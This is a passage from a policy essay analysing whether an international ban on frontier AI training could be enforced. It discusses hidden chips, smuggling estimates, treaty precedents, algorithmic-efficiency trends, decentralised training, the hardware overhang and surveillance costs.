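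Ownership records could help find chips that satellites miss. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a named company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to owners in China. Many of the others probably belong to smaller companies, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says its database focuses on the largest American owners and on China. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million chips are truly unaccounted for. This is a rough ceiling on how big a hidden project could be, and it doesn't show that one exists.

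### What smuggling to China shows

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which gives some idea of how well chip controls work. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. The first started from allegations in court cases and press investigations that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or headed for China. Epoch AI lowered this number to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for undiscovered smuggling, which gave about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by what each probably sold, which gave about 700,000. The biggest uncertainty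 is the share of smuggling that comes to light, which Epoch AI put at anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent.

The median figure is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute, so the controls kept the great majority of chips from smugglers, but it is also about a third of the compute in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two independent estimates of China's total compute, both around 2.8 million H100-equivalents. With that total, the smuggled share would be closer to a quarter, though the totals may not count the same things.

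For a hidden project, the absolute number of chips matters more than either share. Anyone who gathered 660,000 H100s in one place could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in less than five days. The chips are actually spread among many buyers, and some dealers described orders of only 200 or 300. Even so, far more chips get past the controls than a secret lab would need.

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them by renting time on machines in other countries, much as Belrose expected illegal labs to do. Controls that only stop chips from entering China don't prevent this. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that US rules generally allowed such rentals, though the United States tightened the rules in November. The smuggling estimate excludes rented computing power. ChinaTalk says China's total is so uncertain partly because little is known about how much Chinese companies rent, which it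 lists as one of the main reasons.

### If China helped to enforce the rules

The Chinese government opposes American export controls on chips. Selling smuggled chips is legal in China, and in 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 dealers offering them on online marketplaces. Chinese police could have closed many of these businesses if their government had wanted to. An international ban would require them to do so. It would also remove most of the buyers' reason to buy, because companies use smuggled chips to build products they can sell openly, and that would be much harder if the underlying AI models were illegal in both China and the United States.

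So the smuggling figures are good evidence about a unilateral ban backed by export controls, but much weaker evidence about a treaty. A treaty would still be difficult at the start, because China would have to declare the chips it already had and the United States would have to judge whether the list was complete. Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips alone is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, enough to fill 130 data centres of the smallest size satellites can detect. China would have similar doubts about American chips. If no new chips were diverted after the declarations, any hidden stock would slowly wear out and become obsolete. But the first few years would require considerable trust, and police cooperation would not help if the government itself was cheating.

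### Nuclear tests and biological weapons

In a 1963 treaty, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests, which Scher and colleagues note were difficult to detect. A small explosion could look like an earthquake, and the American and Soviet governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Testing moved underground, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. An AI ban that followed this example would cover only training runs too big to hide. It would be easier to enforce, but labs could continue with smaller runs.

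The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned a whole class of weapons but had no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but little proof until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

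The Soviet case shows that a government can sign a ban, break it on a huge scale and keep the secret for years. An AI agreement with inspectors would be much stronger than the Biological Weapons Convention, which had none, and AI chips, unlike biological weapons, depend on a part that only three companies can make. But a secret AI project might need far fewer people than the Soviet program did. Scher and colleagues quote David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI lab, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model with a huge computing budget. They propose asylum for whistleblowers and their families, which might bring someone like Pasechnik forward sooner. He defected 14 years after the convention took effect, and 10,000 hidden H100s could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in less than a year.

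## Would a ban become harder to enforce over time?

A hidden lab that needs 10,000 chips today may need far fewer in a few years, because chips get cheaper and training methods improve. Belrose mentioned this only briefly, but Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, made it central to his case against a long ban.

### Matthew Barnett's argument

In "The possibility of an indefinite AI pause", written for the 2023 debate, Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that new laws would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. He was unsure whether a brief pause would do good or harm, but thought it could easily become a long one. The German government intended its 2011 moratorium on nuclear power to last three months, but it became part of a complete phase-out. An AI pause could be extended in a similar way, because nobody knows how to prove that a new model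 is safe.

Barnett compared a country that defects from a ban to a tax haven. Governments broadly agree that they would gain from a high minimum tax on capital, but any country that undercuts the others draws capital away from them, and repeated attempts to close the havens have failed. AI would offer a defector far greater wealth. The comparison has a weakness, since a tax haven needs little more than a favourable law, while a frontier lab needs chips that other countries can withhold. He answers that a lack of chips will not hold anyone back for long.

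He thought developers would eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, based on an estimate of how much computing the human brain does. That much computing already cost only around $1 million. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. If a ban raised the price of chips by 1,000 per cent, to eleven times its old level, the price would have to halve about three and a half times to return to that level, which would take 7 to 10 years at that rate.

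That calculation assumes that chips keep improving at the old rate and that a hidden lab can buy as many as it can afford. Under an international ban that controlled production, even cheap chips could be very hard to get. But governments cannot ration ideas the way they can ration chips, and Barnett expected better training methods to spread through small experiments and published papers. Stopping that spread would require worldwide monitoring of what people normally regard as free speech. He concluded that a ban lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he said he was uncertain about this.

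### How fast the compute requirement falls

Algorithmic progress is improvement in training methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Barnett relied on a study of image recognition, in which the compute required halved about every nine months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) made a broader estimate by combining 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability.

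They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as C = k log F + b, where k measures how much capability extra compute adds and b measures the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since the models within each generation differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

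This figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues got anything from no improvement to a fiftyfold one, depending on which Llama generation they used. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. (Peter Barnett works at MIRI and is not Matthew Barnett.) For a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, the table shows how the compute needed would fall at a slow rate and at the central estimate, and how long 100 H100s would take to reproduce it.

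| Years into the ban | FLOP needed if it halves yearly | Time on 100 H100s | FLOP needed if it falls sixfold yearly | Time on 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 79 years | 10²⁶ | 79 years |
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 40 years | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 13 years |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 10 years | 5 × 10²³ | 4 months |
| 5 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 years | 1.3 × 10²² | 4 days |

At the sixfold rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would fit under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ after about two and a half years. At the twofold rate, it would take between six and seven years.

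Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, made a similar calculation in a 2026 essay on restraining AI development. He used an older estimate, in which the compute requirement halves every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. At the sixfold rate, those times fall to about 15 months and two and a half years.

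Cheaper training normally helps the leading developers too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes an "access effect", which lets more people train a model of a given quality, and a "performance effect", which lets everyone train a better model on the same budget. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. By then, the biggest spenders had moved on to better models. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their better models to defend everyone else, for instance by detecting cyberattacks from weaker models.

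A ban would largely remove that protection. Newcomers would keep approaching the old frontier while the law stopped the leaders from advancing. Pilz and colleagues describe leaders slowly losing their advantage in the same way when a technology reaches a natural ceiling. A ban that capped only compute would be less severe because the leaders could keep improving their models below the limit, but this would also let them develop dangerous capabilities legally.

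Recent evidence from Anthropic supports the view that methods matter a great deal. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, also credited better algorithms with much of the recent improvement, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). IT之家 reported that he thinks progress may speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow.

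backslashN saw Anthropic's low compute figures as bad news for almost any agreement that relies on checking compute. Plan A lets developers publish better algorithms because every cluster large enough to exploit them would be monitored. If frontier models already need less compute than outsiders thought, unmonitored clusters will become dangerous sooner. But Anthropic's figures cover only training runs, not experiments, and Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so methods might not improve as quickly under a ban.

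### Would methods keep improving under a ban?

Researchers first develop many new AI methods on small amounts of hardware. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study which found that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were developed with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But methods that work in small tests often fail in large ones, so researchers need much bigger runs to learn which ones to trust.

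Some methods also save more compute as models grow. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model at a time, makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, is a real example. Its advantage over the designs it replaced grows with scale, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

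Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this as moderate evidence that limiting algorithms without limiting compute would not work. The outlook is more encouraging for a ban that limits compute, because some algorithmic improvements will then be worth much less to a hidden lab, and others may never be discovered. The sixfold estimate comes from years when compute was growing fast, and Ho and colleagues had to assume that methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. A lab with 100 chips would probably fall behind the figures in the last two columns of the table.

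AI itself could make a ban harder to enforce. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had probably already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", at which capabilities improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much. A hidden lab with a copy of a model like Anthropic's would need far fewer human researchers. It would still need chips to run the model and test ideas, so a lab with a few hundred chips could not simply match Anthropic's pace.

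A sixfold yearly fall therefore looks too fast for a small hidden lab under a well-enforced ban, but less clearly so for a government with tens of thousands of undeclared chips and a stolen frontier model.

### Restricting research

Governments could also forbid the research itself. Peter Barnett thinks any ban meant to last more than a few months would need some limits on research, because progress in methods is almost impossible to reverse.

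Aaron Scher, lead author of MIRI's draft agreement, lists 28 ways to check that countries are keeping such limits. Some are familiar from other fields. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors full-time at every American nuclear plant since 1978. Others would be new to most researchers, such as software that scans all of a lab's code for forbidden methods, or sting operations to catch people willing to join a secret project. Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the best ways to find hidden projects.

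His most hopeful point is that few people can advance the frontier. He estimates their number in the thousands or tens of thousands, and guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level once the work became a crime.

If progress slowed in proportion to effort, a tenth of the effort would take ten years to produce what now takes one. A hundredfold fall in the compute requirement would then take about 26 years instead of two and a half, which would greatly change the prospects of a long ban. But progress might slow by less than that, since the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas. Scher calls his figure speculative. It also depends on people fearing prosecution, and that fear would not deter scientists working in secret for their own government.

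Hidden chips would remain the hardest part of a ban to enforce, because interviewing known researchers and reading the code of declared companies would not help inspectors with a data centre they don't know about. If AI can do most of the research, a secret project may have hardly any staff who could inform on it. Peter Barnett therefore wants governments to act before developers build such models. A model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a few can run it, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that its owner has deleted every copy. If a ban came after such models were built, governments would have to police the use of AI as well as its development.

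### Training over the internet

Developers usually train large models in one place because the chips have to exchange huge amounts of data. Decentralised training spreads the work over many sites, each of which might be too small for inspectors to notice.

Decentralised training runs are still modest in scale but growing. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters this way, using about 6 × 10²² FLOP. In 2026 another group completed Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, using roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about 1/200 of 10²⁶ FLOP and half of MIRI's limit. By the table's estimate, it is also about the compute needed to match the capability of a 10²⁶ FLOP run after three years of sixfold progress a year. A long ban would therefore have to deal with decentralised training even if the runs stopped growing.

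Peter Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering the number of chips people may keep undeclared. Internet providers could also look for unusual data flows, though a competent group might disguise them. Each measure would bring more ordinary computer owners under the rules.

### The hardware overhang

Governments would face a different problem when they ended a ban. Belrose pointed out that most proposals stop the training of new models but let chip companies carry on. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would be 16 times greater after ten years and 256 times greater after twenty. If governments lifted the ban all at once, capabilities might jump too quickly for anyone to find and correct dangerous behaviour in one generation of models before the next arrived. Matthew Barnett added that governments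 might foresee this jump and keep extending the ban to avoid it.

Better methods could also accumulate during a ban. After three years, a training budget would go 2.3 times as far at Belrose's rate, but 216 times as far if algorithms improved sixfold each year. The larger danger in a short ban would therefore be a buildup of unused methods. Restrictions on research would reduce that buildup, but a ban on training alone might not.

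Governments could also limit the chips, either by capping production or by restricting research on better AI chips, an option Scher considers. Inspectors could check compliance with the research limits at the few companies that make these chips. Belrose expected limiting chips to be politically harder than pausing software, because the same kinds of chips go into games consoles and many other products. Even without a cap, a ban would probably slow chip development, since AI companies are now Nvidia's main customers and would have less reason to buy. Her figure of 16 may therefore be too high for a ten-year ban.

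Governments could also lift a ban in steps. If they doubled the legal limit on training every six months, a sixteenfold increase would take two years, and they could stop if something went wrong. Belrose thought politics would make an orderly schedule unlikely, and that progress would still be faster than if there had been no pause. Carlsmith favours a similar stepwise approach, with a safety review before each new level of capability.

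He also identifies a problem that applies mainly to an international ban. Reviewers would need to know how an American model worked to judge whether it was safe, and the US government would expect any Chinese reviewer to pass the details to Beijing. Those details could then speed up a secret Chinese project. A simple halt avoids this problem but leaves no agreed way to end the ban.

Holly Elmore, who argued for a pause in the 2023 debate, rejects the overhang argument. She groups it with objections that she says come mostly from apologists for the AI industry. That may explain why some people repeat the argument, but it doesn't show that it is wrong. The overhang is a good reason to plan how a ban would end, but a much weaker reason not to begin one, because governments can control how quickly they raise the limit.

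### The cost in liberty

Carlsmith finds policing chips somewhat frightening, but he distinguishes it sharply from policing ideas. Governments would need surveillance that he calls "extremely scary in itself" to be highly confident that nobody anywhere was secretly improving algorithms. Scher warns that officials could misuse some of his own proposals to suppress political opponents or legitimate research.

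At first, this surveillance would fall mainly on chip owners and on the thousands or tens of thousands of people who can advance frontier AI. It would seriously intrude on their lives, but it would be far from a global police state. Matthew Barnett's fear becomes more realistic if training gets cheap enough for anyone to do it. One H100 running for a year performs about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year, one that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP could be trained on that chip in a year after about five years of progress. If the compute needed halved each year, this would take about 13 years. Peter Barnett agrees that controlling compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough. Successful limits on research could postpone that point by decades, so moderate surveillance early on might prevent the need for much more later.

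International enforcement could also concentrate power. Carlsmith thinks a national AI regulator could approve AI systems without building any, as the American aviation regulator does with aircraft. No neutral body has that authority over the United States and China. The two countries might have to merge their AI projects, or one might try to use military superiority to impose the rules on everyone else. He thinks expiry dates and several independent oversight bodies would reduce the risk. An unrestrained race could also leave one company or government with overwhelming power, so he does not treat concentration of power as a risk of bans alone.

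Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous AI development for at least a few years, mostly by controlling compute. He calls the difficulty of policing algorithms a serious and possibly fatal barrier to a ban lasting decades.

Governments might abandon a long ban before it became oppressive. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Matthew Barnett, argued that people and states would almost certainly end a pause rather than accept totalitarianism. The history of encryption gives him some support. The US government long treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary computer users strong encryption, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case, and by 2000 the government had relaxed most of its export rules.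 It did not try to search everyone's computer, but it also had much less to fear from private encryption than a government would from an AI it believed could kill everyone.
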